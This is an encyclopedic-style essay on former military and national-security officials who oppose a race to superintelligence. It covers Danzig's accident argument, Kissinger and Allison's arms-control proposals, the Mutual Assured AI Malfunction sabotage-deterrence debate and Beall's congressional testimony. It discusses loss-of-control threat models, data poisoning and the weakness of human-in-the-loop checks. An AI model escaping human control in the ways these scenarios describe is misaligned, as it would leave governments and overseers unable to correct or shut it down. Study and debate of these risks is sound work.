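# Retired military and national-security officials who oppose the race to superintelligence

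## The race to superintelligence and the officials who speak against it

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they intend to build it, and the United States government describes AI as a contest with China that it must win. A few former senior military, defence or national-security officials have publicly said that companies and states should not race to build superintelligence.

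The best-known example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The retired officials who signed include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, according to Ammon News' *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*. Des Browne, British defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, also signed. All three helped run the security policy of a nuclear power, and the prohibition they support would still allow a good deal of military AI.

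### Superintelligence and the AI that armed forces use

The definition comes from the statement's preamble. To outperform "all humans," a system has to beat the best specialists at nearly all mental work. A chess engine beats them only at chess. A general-purpose model that matches a good analyst on most subjects is broad enough but does not outperform the best specialists.

Armies use much more modest systems. American forces, for example, use software called the Maven Smart System to combine surveillance and intelligence data and pick out possible targets. In September 2026, the trade outlet Defense One reported that Maven was turning into the Pentagon's "everything app". The outlet also covered the government's new AI policy in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). China's armed forces want AI for similar reasons. Kitsch Liao of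 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the US broadcaster VOA that the People's Liberation Army hopes to make decisions faster so that it can act before its adversaries.

An official can favour all of this and still oppose superintelligence. The text Mullen signed does not call for the Pentagon to give up Maven. Targeting software can kill the wrong people, but it does a limited job and a commander can take it out of service. The main fear about superintelligence is loss of control, meaning that no person or government could direct, correct or shut down the system.

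The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because an armed force that buys a company's best general-purpose model for staff work is also paying a company that may be trying to build superintelligence. The definition does not settle how much a defence ministry can buy without contributing to the race.

### How it became a race

AI companies have made superintelligence their goal. *Sam Altman reaffirms OpenAI’s work towards superintelligence* (2025) recounts that Altman, the head of OpenAI, marked the second birthday of ChatGPT in early January 2025 with a post called "Reflections". In a passage that TIME quotes, he wrote that his company was starting to aim past artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) and towards "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Altman's rivals talk in similar terms. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang,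 the chief AI officer of Meta, which is also in the race, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". VOA reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than themselves, and that he urged researchers to leave the "default path".

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved that November, made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for the AI supply chain. DX is the Pentagon's top priority grade, and it obliges suppliers to fill rated orders ahead of others.

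The commission defines AGI as systems that are as good as people or better in every cognitive domain, which is the usual meaning, but adds that they would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which amounts to superintelligence. The commission therefore proposed a state-backed race to superintelligence, and Randall Schriver, a former assistant secretary of defense, was among the commissioners who voted for it. There is less evidence that China is racing towards the same goal. In the report's introduction, the commissioners describe heavy Chinese subsidies for a range of industries, including AI, batteries, robotics and chips. This shows an industrial rivalry, but not that Beijing has set out to build AI that outperforms everyone at everything.

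The commission can only advise. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, responded to its proposal by saying "An AGI race is a suicide race", according to Common Dreams, a progressive opinion site.

The Trump administration then made racing official policy, though for a different prize. On 23 July 2025 it published an AI Action Plan. The opening line, on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page, describes America as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The annotated text in *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares the contest to the space race and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem sets global standards and reaps economic and military benefits. A country could win that contest by selling more chips and models than its rival, without anyone building superintelligence. The plan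 lists the adoption of AI in the Defense Department as a separate item, alongside research on making AI systems interpretable and controllable.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research. In the executive order, reproduced on Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page, he declared that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. Common Dreams treats the order as a successor to the commission's idea, noting that it compares the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order does resemble that idea, but applying AI to scientific research is some way from a crash programme to build AGI.

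On 13 September 2026 the president put the policy in a slogan, telling a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins". At the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology and announced that the technology's official name would change. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes the new version of the slogan as "whoever wins SI, whoever wins super intelligence, wins". On 29 September he signed an order changing the name, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of "the era of Super Intelligence". Less than a week later he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to keep America in the lead, as RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports.

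In the order, "SI" has the same scope that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law, so it does not mean superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order in full. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal commentary, gives the older definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That includes, for example, a program that forecasts demand for truck parts. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition closer to the order's rhetoric.

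The new name still matters politically. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* argues that once agencies and companies speak of superintelligence as something America should lead in, people stop asking whether to build it and ask only how to win. This is a prediction, and the article offers no measurement of it. A more immediate problem is confusion over what the term means. A retired general who backs American leadership in "SI" may mean only better logistics software, so that backing does not by itself make him a supporter of superintelligence in the 2025 statement's sense.

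The president most recently stated his position in November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. VOA quotes him as calling AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that call for care, and he said the United States would oppose any global regulation that might stifle it. The White House's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, had already stated that America leads because it refuses to stifle its industry and that advanced AI brings new national-security considerations. The administration therefore acknowledges danger but has not treated it as a reason to stop.

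### Who the former officials are, and what leaving office changes

Here, a former security official is anyone, military or civilian, who has left a senior post in the armed forces, a defence ministry, an intelligence service or a national-security staff. Mullen was a career naval officer, but Rice's background was in diplomacy and Browne's in the House of Commons. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, lists two more former civilian officials among the signatories of its own, earlier statement on the risk of extinction from AI: Andy Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, and Mark Beall, who directed AI strategy and policy there. By signing that statement, they committed to taking the risk seriously but not to any particular remedy, so their signatures are not evidence that they support a ban.

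Serving officers have much less freedom to speak out than retired ones. An American general can argue against a policy inside the chain of command, and can give Congress a personal view when a committee asks for one, but public campaigning is more restricted. The Pentagon reviews what officers publish on policy, and military law makes it an offence for a commissioned officer to use contemptuous words about the president. A general who signed a call for prohibition in the autumn of 2026 would have been opposing his commander-in-chief's declared policy. Civilian appointees do not risk a court martial, but the president can dismiss them.

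Retirement removes most of these limits, but not all. Retired regular officers on military pay remain formally subject to the military code, though prosecutions over speech are very rare, and anyone who has held a clearance has a lifelong duty to protect the secrets they learned. That is one reason former officials tend to argue in general terms. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the Treasury office that screens foreign investment for security risks, is typical. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, he says that people trying to use AI for bioweapons research is just the sort of misuse he and his colleagues worried about in government, but he does not say what they had seen.

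Former officials lose current knowledge and the power to act on it. Some keep a clearance through advisory boards or contractors, but access depends on a present need, not past rank. Mullen retired in 2011, and Rice left the post of national security adviser in January 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT appeared. Their signatures don't show that they have seen secret evidence about Chinese laboratories or the newest American models. They do have experience of how governments judge a rival's intentions with poor information, and of how often complicated systems fail in a crisis. That experience is relevant to whether a race would be dangerous, but it gives them no special authority on whether superintelligence is close or technically controllable.

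None of these former officials can order a laboratory to stop, though Browne, who sits in the House of Lords, can vote on legislation. Leaving government also frees people to work for defence contractors and AI companies, so readers have good reason to check the affiliations of former officials on either side.

### Four positions that people confuse

In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded to Wang's essay by urging Congress to rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. These are separate policies, and a person can support one and reject another, but campaigners often combine them, and newspapers do the same.

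The 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The ban would not cover today's AI. Mullen and Rice hold this position to the extent that signing the statement commits them to it. Browne has also argued for a ban in his own words.

Pacing would slow progress toward superintelligence without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on 12 September 2026 for the industry to slow the rate at which its best models improve, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Martin says they did not ask for a halt because people in the industry tend to believe that if a technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it. An indefinite pause therefore looks futile to them, while slowing down might allow time for safeguards. He also sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither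 Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. The security signatories of the 2025 statement ask for more than pacing, under which a company could still build superintelligence before anyone had shown that it was safe.

Other proposals restrict how armed forces may use AI but do not restrict the laboratories developing it. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA points out that the promise appears in no written statement from the talks, and its reporters mention no way for either side to check that the other is complying. Even a firm treaty of this kind would not slow civilian companies, and both governments have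 continued racing despite the promise. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, are closest to this position because they were concerned about accidents and about mishaps or disputes growing into larger conflicts. Kissinger died in 2023, two years before the call for prohibition.

Other former officials want the United States to beat China in AI. Schriver and his fellow commissioners took that position in 2024, and a number of former officers share it, chiefly because they think a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of going fast. Those who want America to have superintelligence first disagree with Browne and could not sign the 2025 statement without changing their minds. But an officer who wants America ahead in drones, cyber defence and intelligence analysis could sign it and keep his view. Beall has built his case on that difference.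 He has told Congress that the United States is in two races with China, and that it should win the one for commercial and military advantage and stay out of the one to superintelligence.

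## Richard Danzig and Henry Kissinger on accidents and escalation

Richard Danzig, secretary of the US Navy from 1998 to 2001, asked whether a technological lead makes America safer years before Beall testified to Congress. In May 2018 he published *Technology Roulette*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on how armed forces lose control of what they build. James Cartwright, a retired Marine general and former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sat on the panel at its launch, though this does not imply that he endorsed the report.

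Danzig wrote about the AI, synthetic biology and autonomous weapons that armed forces were already buying or could soon expect, so people who apply his argument to superintelligence are extending it beyond his subject. He used "loss of control" to mean any case in which a system does serious harm that its owners did not intend. A missile battery that fires at the wrong aircraft counts, even if its crew can switch it off a minute later.

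### Why a lead is not the same as safety

Danzig accepts that American forces have good reasons to want better technology than their adversaries have. The main one is deterrence, since an enemy who expects to lose is less likely to attack. But deterrence only influences people deciding whether to attack, so it does not prevent a missile battery from malfunctioning or a virus from escaping a laboratory. A country could therefore lead in every military technology and still face more danger than before.

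Danzig also thinks that the pursuit of superiority makes accidents more likely. New systems tend to be complicated and opaque, and they interact with other new systems in untested ways. Rivals then copy them. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), which draws on an interview with Danzig and on his report, lists the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft as technologies America could not monopolize for good. Countries that copy a technology may spend less on safety, and a pathogen or computer virus that one of them releases by mistake can easily reach the United States.

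Danzig concedes that nobody can reliably estimate these risks. He can show that a technological lead creates risks that deterrence does not remove, but not that they outweigh the benefits. An officer who is more worried about China than about accidents could accept his argument and still want to race.

### Accidents, interactions and sabotage

Danzig expects three kinds of failure: accidents, "emergent effects" and sabotage. There have been many accidents with nuclear weapons. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear weapons, neither of which detonated. The bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll was much more powerful than its designers had predicted, and its fallout contaminated more than 600 people. Machine learning adds errors that a person would not make. In a fatal 2016 crash, for example, Tesla's Autopilot failed to tell the white side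 of a lorry from the bright sky.

An emergent effect comes from the interaction of parts that may each be working as intended. In Foreign Policy in 2018, Paul Scharre, who hosted the launch of Danzig's report, described such effects in stock markets, where trading algorithms have reacted to one another so fast that prices collapsed within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that suspend trading, but a battlefield has no regulator to halt the fighting. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where Danzig was a senior adviser, found the same property in American nuclear deterrence. They concluded from the errors and incidents of the Cuban missile crisis that the whole system could fail without an obvious failure in any component.

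Danzig's own example is July 1914, when the great powers had mobilisation plans built around railways and telegraphs, and whoever mobilised first stood to gain. When the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without also attacking France, his generals told him the plan could not be changed without throwing the army into chaos. Each timetable worked, but together they left the Kaiser with fewer choices than he had thought. Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered compared with leaders' willingness to fight.

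Sabotage is easier when defenders don't fully understand their own systems. An enemy can feed misleading examples to a machine-learning system so that it learns the wrong patterns, a technique called data poisoning. Testing offers limited protection because an army will meet some of the enemy's tricks for the first time in battle, whereas carmakers can try their software on public roads.

Danzig may be too pessimistic about accidents. Some scholars of technological risk hold that failures are built into complex, tightly connected systems ("normal accidents" theory), while others hold that well-run organisations can prevent most of them ("high reliability" theory). Danzig is closer to the first group. *Machine Failing* (2024), published in the *Texas National Security Review*, puts much of the blame on how armed forces buy and develop software, practices they could change. Its examples include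 the navigation software on the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017. But improving procurement takes time, and a race gives officials a reason to skip that work.

### The human in the loop

The Pentagon usually answers such worries by keeping a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve the use of lethal force. Danzig judged this safeguard to be of "little and declining benefit". Modern commanders rarely see a battle directly. The person who approves a strike relies on a picture that computers assemble from radar, satellite and drone data. If a program has wrongly blamed Russia for a North Korean cyberattack, a president could deliberate at length and still retaliate against the wrong country.

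Sometimes the operator has no time to think. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence battery's computer misidentified a British jet as hostile. The operator did not override the computer's decision to fire quickly enough, and the missile killed both crewmen. The US Army then ordered its Patriot batteries out of automatic mode. One unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and a US Navy pilot died.

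Handing control back to a person can also cause an accident. In 2009 a minor sensor fault caused the autopilot of Air France flight 447 to disconnect over the Atlantic. The junior pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

These cases show that human checks fail, but not that armed forces would be safer without them. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. He doubted that a real first strike would consist of only five missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launch. Petrov had time and a second source of information, which the Patriot crews lacked. Science advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a Washington non-profit, similarly fear that a human in the loop of nuclear command may be necessary but not sufficient, because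 AI can corrupt the information that person relies on.

### What Danzig recommends

Danzig wants the Pentagon to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks. He also wants it to design new systems that can fail without causing disaster and recover quickly, because adding safeguards once a military depends on a technology is very expensive and may be impossible. Some weapons could have an off switch like that of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, which was programmed to shut down on a set date.

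His report also reprints a checklist by Jason Matheny, who then ran IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm. Before starting a programme, officials should estimate how soon a rival state or a terrorist group could turn the technology into a weapon, and ask how foreign intelligence might misread the work and whether the United States would regret having developed the technology if someone stole or copied it. This last question is the closest the report comes to suggesting that the United States might choose not to develop a technology, but the checklist does not specify what answer should stop a programme.

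Danzig recommends helping adversaries control their own technology, which he calls the most demanding of his recommendations. He proposes agreed reporting of accidents, shared controls, joint contingency plans and, where possible, treaties. He knows that nuclear arms control took laborious negotiation and produced imperfect results, but the world has nine nuclear powers today instead of the dozens that many experts expected in the 1960s.

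### Kissinger and Allison's nuclear lessons

Henry Kissinger helped negotiate some of those agreements as national security adviser and then secretary of state to Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. In October 2023, he published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in *Foreign Affairs* with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense. Kissinger and Allison (2023) argue that unconstrained AI could bring catastrophe to the United States and the world, and that governments should act before they know exactly how that would happen.

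The main lesson they take from the Cold War is that bitter enemies can share some interests. Neither Washington nor Moscow wanted more nuclear states, or a bomb in the hands of terrorists, so each secured its own arsenal and shared some of its methods with the other. The two sides invented locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code, agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance and banned tests in the atmosphere. In 1972 they limited missile defences, partly to reduce the temptation to strike first in a crisis. Much of this happened while both were trying to get ahead. Des Browne later drew a comparison with nuclear weapons too, but in support of a ban.

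Kissinger and Allison also recount that in 1946 the United States proposed to hand its atomic weapons to a new international authority and forbid every country from making its own. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb three years later. Kissinger and Allison argue that the 2023 proposals to pause AI for six months, abolish it or govern it through a global body repeat that failure, because they require leading states to give up sovereignty. They write that no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

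Great powers have sometimes renounced dangerous weapons, so that claim is too strong if it means they never do. In 1969 Nixon, with Kissinger as his national security adviser, gave up America's biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. But the United States had nuclear weapons and did not think it needed biological ones as well. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly expanded its programme. Governments can give up a weapon they consider dispensable, but they would probably see superintelligence as more like the atomic bomb. A ban without verification would also invite cheating.

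The essay gives three reasons why AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the work and are likely to undervalue national interests. AI is digital, so inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles. It also advances too quickly for negotiations that last decades. Kissinger had worried about inspection for some time. MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019) quotes him as saying that with AI "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", which gives each side a reason to hide its work.

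Kissinger and Allison's proposals are modest compared with the danger they describe. They wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to meet privately and explain how each judged the risks, what he was doing to prevent catastrophic uses and how he was keeping his country's companies from endangering other countries. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them. In the United States, a national commission would propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before companies release new models. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants could come later. Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to start government talks on AI, and their officials held the first session in Geneva in May 2024.

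The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* asks how Washington can persuade Beijing to help keep AI from spreading to others while American export controls restrict China's own access to advanced chips. Kissinger and Allison assume that two leading powers can act like partners in a duopoly, but China has less reason to help enforce the rules if it thinks they are there to keep it in second place.

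Neither *Technology Roulette* nor the *Foreign Affairs* essay calls for a prohibition of superintelligence. Danzig does not discuss one, and Kissinger and Allison dismiss the closest proposals at the time. Both texts support talks with rivals, and *Technology Roulette* casts doubt on the idea that a lead brings safety, but this does not make Danzig, Kissinger or Allison supporters of the 2025 statement.

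### How a lead could start a war

Danzig noticed that new technology can reward whoever strikes first. A cyber weapon, for example, depends on a flaw in the enemy's software, and an attacker who sees the enemy repairing such flaws may have to use the weapon or lose it. The escalation argument about superintelligence applies similar reasoning to a whole national programme:

1. One state gets close to superintelligence, or its rival believes that it has.
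2. The rival expects the leader to gain an advantage that it can never reverse, perhaps including a way to disable its nuclear deterrent.
3. Waiting now looks more dangerous to the rival than acting, so it sabotages the project or attacks it.
4. The leading state retaliates, and the conflict grows.

This sequence can happen if the rival believes that it is about to lose for good, even if nobody wants a war or has built superintelligence. Beall's claim that nobody can win the race to superintelligence relies partly on this danger.

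The fullest version comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by three technologists: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They quote Danzig, but their argument is more specific than his. They expect the decisive moment to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A country a few months ahead could then pull away. It could also lose control of the result, so even its allies would have reason to be alarmed.

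Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take little comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence was for peaceful purposes. They add that countries with weak AI programmes might prefer open war if they saw no other way to stop the leading country.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what would tempt a state to attack before a rival obtained AI that matches people, and they consider such an attack much less likely than Hendrycks and his co-authors do. A leader would have to believe that the technology would change the balance of power, that the change was close, and that an attack would delay it long enough to be worth the retaliation. Governments often doubt at least one of these. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar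 Delaney question whether anyone would gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion could turn a gap of months into a very large one. Both sides rely on forecasts, because no one has observed a full recursion.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to use the fear as a deterrent, in a scheme they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each power would refrain from seeking sole control of superintelligence because it would know that its rivals would disable the project. Rivals would threaten to stop the project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack afterwards as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme.

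Sabotage would begin quietly, with spying and then with insiders or hackers who degrade a training run. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the building. Large data centres are hard to hide and cannot easily be built underground, because they give off so much heat. They are also vulnerable, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But neither country has nuclear weapons, so bombing a site in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be much riskier.

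To keep this stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree on what they will tolerate, keep data centres away from cities and develop ways to verify how those centres are used. They reject the Manhattan Project that the US-China commission proposed, because China would notice it and respond. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities and neither side could verify that the other was complying.

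### Can a rival see the threshold?

A threat to sabotage a project once it reaches a certain point works only if the side making the threat can tell when that happens. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it can in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which leave little physical evidence. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025, it surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

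Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence and sabotage a harmless project. If American spies missed a real breakthrough, the United States would not respond with sabotage and deterrence would fail. Each side would also know that the other might act on a false alarm, which gives it a reason to attack first. Better spying would only partly solve these problems, because an agent who can monitor a laboratory can usually steal from it too.

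Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never needed exact lines. The United States has not said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. They also say that in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, another of their critics, thinks it could take days or weeks.

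Neither reply fully answers Arnold. A company can automate its research in secret, one task at a time, which is much harder to notice than an attack that blacks out a country. DeepSeek is weaker evidence than he suggests, since R1 only roughly matched an American model that was already on sale. Still, governments that misjudged an ordinary commercial model could easily misjudge a secret one. Kissinger's worry about secrecy supports this concern.

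### Would sabotage stay limited?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American research institute that advises the Pentagon, object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage is itself coercive and that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. They also doubt that the threat would deter a government from continuing its programme, since it would lose about as much by stopping as by being attacked.

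Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. In their view, a state that tries to dominate the world is the aggressor, and sabotage in gradual, well-understood steps would be safer than sudden sabotage. They also argue that a government determined to continue would be slowed by having to spend heavily on protecting its laboratories, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

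They are probably right that the danger does not begin with MAIM, but this does not show that MAIM would reduce it. Gradual steps help only if both governments understand them in the same way. A government that finds a damaged cooling system has to guess whether the damage was a warning, the start of a larger attack or an ordinary breakdown. Danzig's point about deterrence applies here too, since the threat of sabotage does not prevent a government from misreading an accident.

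Hendrycks and Khoja also weaken the case against a prohibition. *Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, yet they say that the more stable forms of MAIM need verification too. If inspectors could confirm that a data centre was not running a recursion, governments could use the same inspections to enforce a ban. The remaining disagreement is about how to get states to accept inspections, which Hendrycks and Khoja think will happen only under the threat of sabotage.

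Some researchers accept the escalation argument but draw a different conclusion from it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because it raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurances between rivals and societies that can absorb a shock. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would rely mostly on resilience, so that coming second looks survivable and a rival has less reason to panic. Their plan would not slow American laboratories, which shows that a person can share Hendrycks's fear of escalation without wanting a ban.

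### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed one of Danzig's subjects when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's new name for AI. He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

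The omission matters because the leaders did put something else in writing that week. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Kissinger and Allison quote the same sentence from Ronald Reagan. In 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. The 2026 understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but the public knows its terms only from Bessent's description.

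His description is also ambiguous. "Any military decisions" would include the choice of a single target, whereas "major military actions" might cover only the start of a campaign. Kitsch Liao told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation. Danzig described this problem in 2018. Human involvement provides little check on a decision if the commander approves whatever appears on the screen.

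Bessent said that the understanding would not affect the competition. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that he called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying of the race, "We must stay ahead". Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump spoke after the meeting of "joint guardrails" and moderate regulation, but not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value".

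The understanding therefore limits what armed forces do with AI and leaves companies free to develop it. A company could train a superintelligent system, and a defence ministry could buy it, without violating the understanding, as long as a person approved each major military action. The understanding also would not prevent the war that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear. A president could order an attack on a rival's data centres because he thought his country was about to lose the race, and the order would comply because a human had made the decision.

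## Mark Beall's testimony to Congress: two races with China

Mark Beall has asked Congress for much faster adoption of AI by American forces and for the US government to be ready to negotiate with China over superintelligence. This is close to the reverse of the Shenzhen understanding.

Beall was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon created in 2018 to bring AI into the armed forces. He is now president of the AI Policy Network. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) lists both posts in its author notes. He had also been a special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, working on competition between great powers, according to *Mark Beall*, an ACT-IAC biography from his Pentagon years. He never held a post as senior as Mullen's or Rice's, but unlike them, he had a government job devoted mainly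 to AI policy.

Beall also worked at Amazon Web Services and co-founded and led Gladstone AI, according to Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall*. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* identifies Gladstone as the consulting firm behind a State Department report on the security risks of advanced AI. Beall now works for the AI Policy Network, which the AI Policy Institute, set up by the same founder, calls "an advocacy and lobbying non-profit". He therefore speaks as a lobbyist as well as a former official. He offers no classified evidence, so his case depends on his reasoning.

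### What Beall told the committee

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party subtitled its hearing of 25 June 2025 "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Beall agreed only in part. In his written testimony, he says that the United States is in two races with China. One is for an economic, military and geopolitical edge. He regards it as ordinary great-power competition with new tools, and he wants America to win it. The other is the race to superintelligence, which he says pits humanity "against time and our own creation" and "cannot be won – only survived". He warns that if any nation built superintelligence in today's conditions, the system could destroy electrical grids or develop incurable viruses.

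Beall's programme has three pillars, which he calls protect, promote and prepare. To protect American technology, he would stop the Chinese military from buying, stealing or downloading it. He told the committee that smugglers had moved an estimated 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in the previous year. To promote American technology, he would deregulate, sell American systems to allies before they turn to Chinese ones, and use AI to make the US military "twice as lethal at half the cost". The third pillar is the only one that deals mainly with superintelligence. For it, he asked Congress for a classified programme that would test advanced systems for the risks of loss of control and use as weapons.

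Beall also thinks that Washington should be open to a narrow deal with Beijing, but he has argued for this more strongly on some occasions than on others. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), a talk that the research non-profit FAR.AI published on 31 May, he told an audience of technologists that America probably needs a "grand bargain with the Chinese" and a treaty. In his written testimony, he said that "we may need" a treaty and that a deal might follow if the two sides could verify it. In his spoken testimony, published in the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he mentioned neither a treaty nor a race that cannot be won. He said that the United States must consider a narrow dialogue if very powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent.

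That condition weakens the proposal considerably, because governments that waited until an uncontrollable system appeared imminent might have only months to agree on inspections. Beall was cautious before the committee, but he signed the 2025 statement that October and added his own comment.

### Why he does not ask for a unilateral halt

Beall considers the race dangerous, but he asks for a verified deal instead of urging the United States to simply leave it. A simplified example shows why. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Beall or any study.

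Two states, A and B, each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Both score 0 if both hold back. A state that wins and keeps control scores 10, and its rival scores −10. If the winner loses control, both score −100. The chance of that is 20% whenever anyone races, and two racers are equally likely to win. A's expected scores are as follows:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
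| A holds back | 0 | −28 |
| A races | −12 | −20 |

If A races alone, it has an 80% chance of scoring 10 and a 20% chance of scoring −100, so its expected score is 8 − 20 = −12. If only B races, A has an 80% chance of scoring −10 and the same 20% chance of scoring −100, so its expected score is −8 − 20 = −28. If both race, A's chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving an expected score of −20 from the possible loss of control.

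A does best by copying B, holding back if B holds back and racing if B races. A unilateral halt is the worst outcome in the table, because A gives up its chance of winning and still suffers if B loses control. A deal that both sides keep gives each 0.

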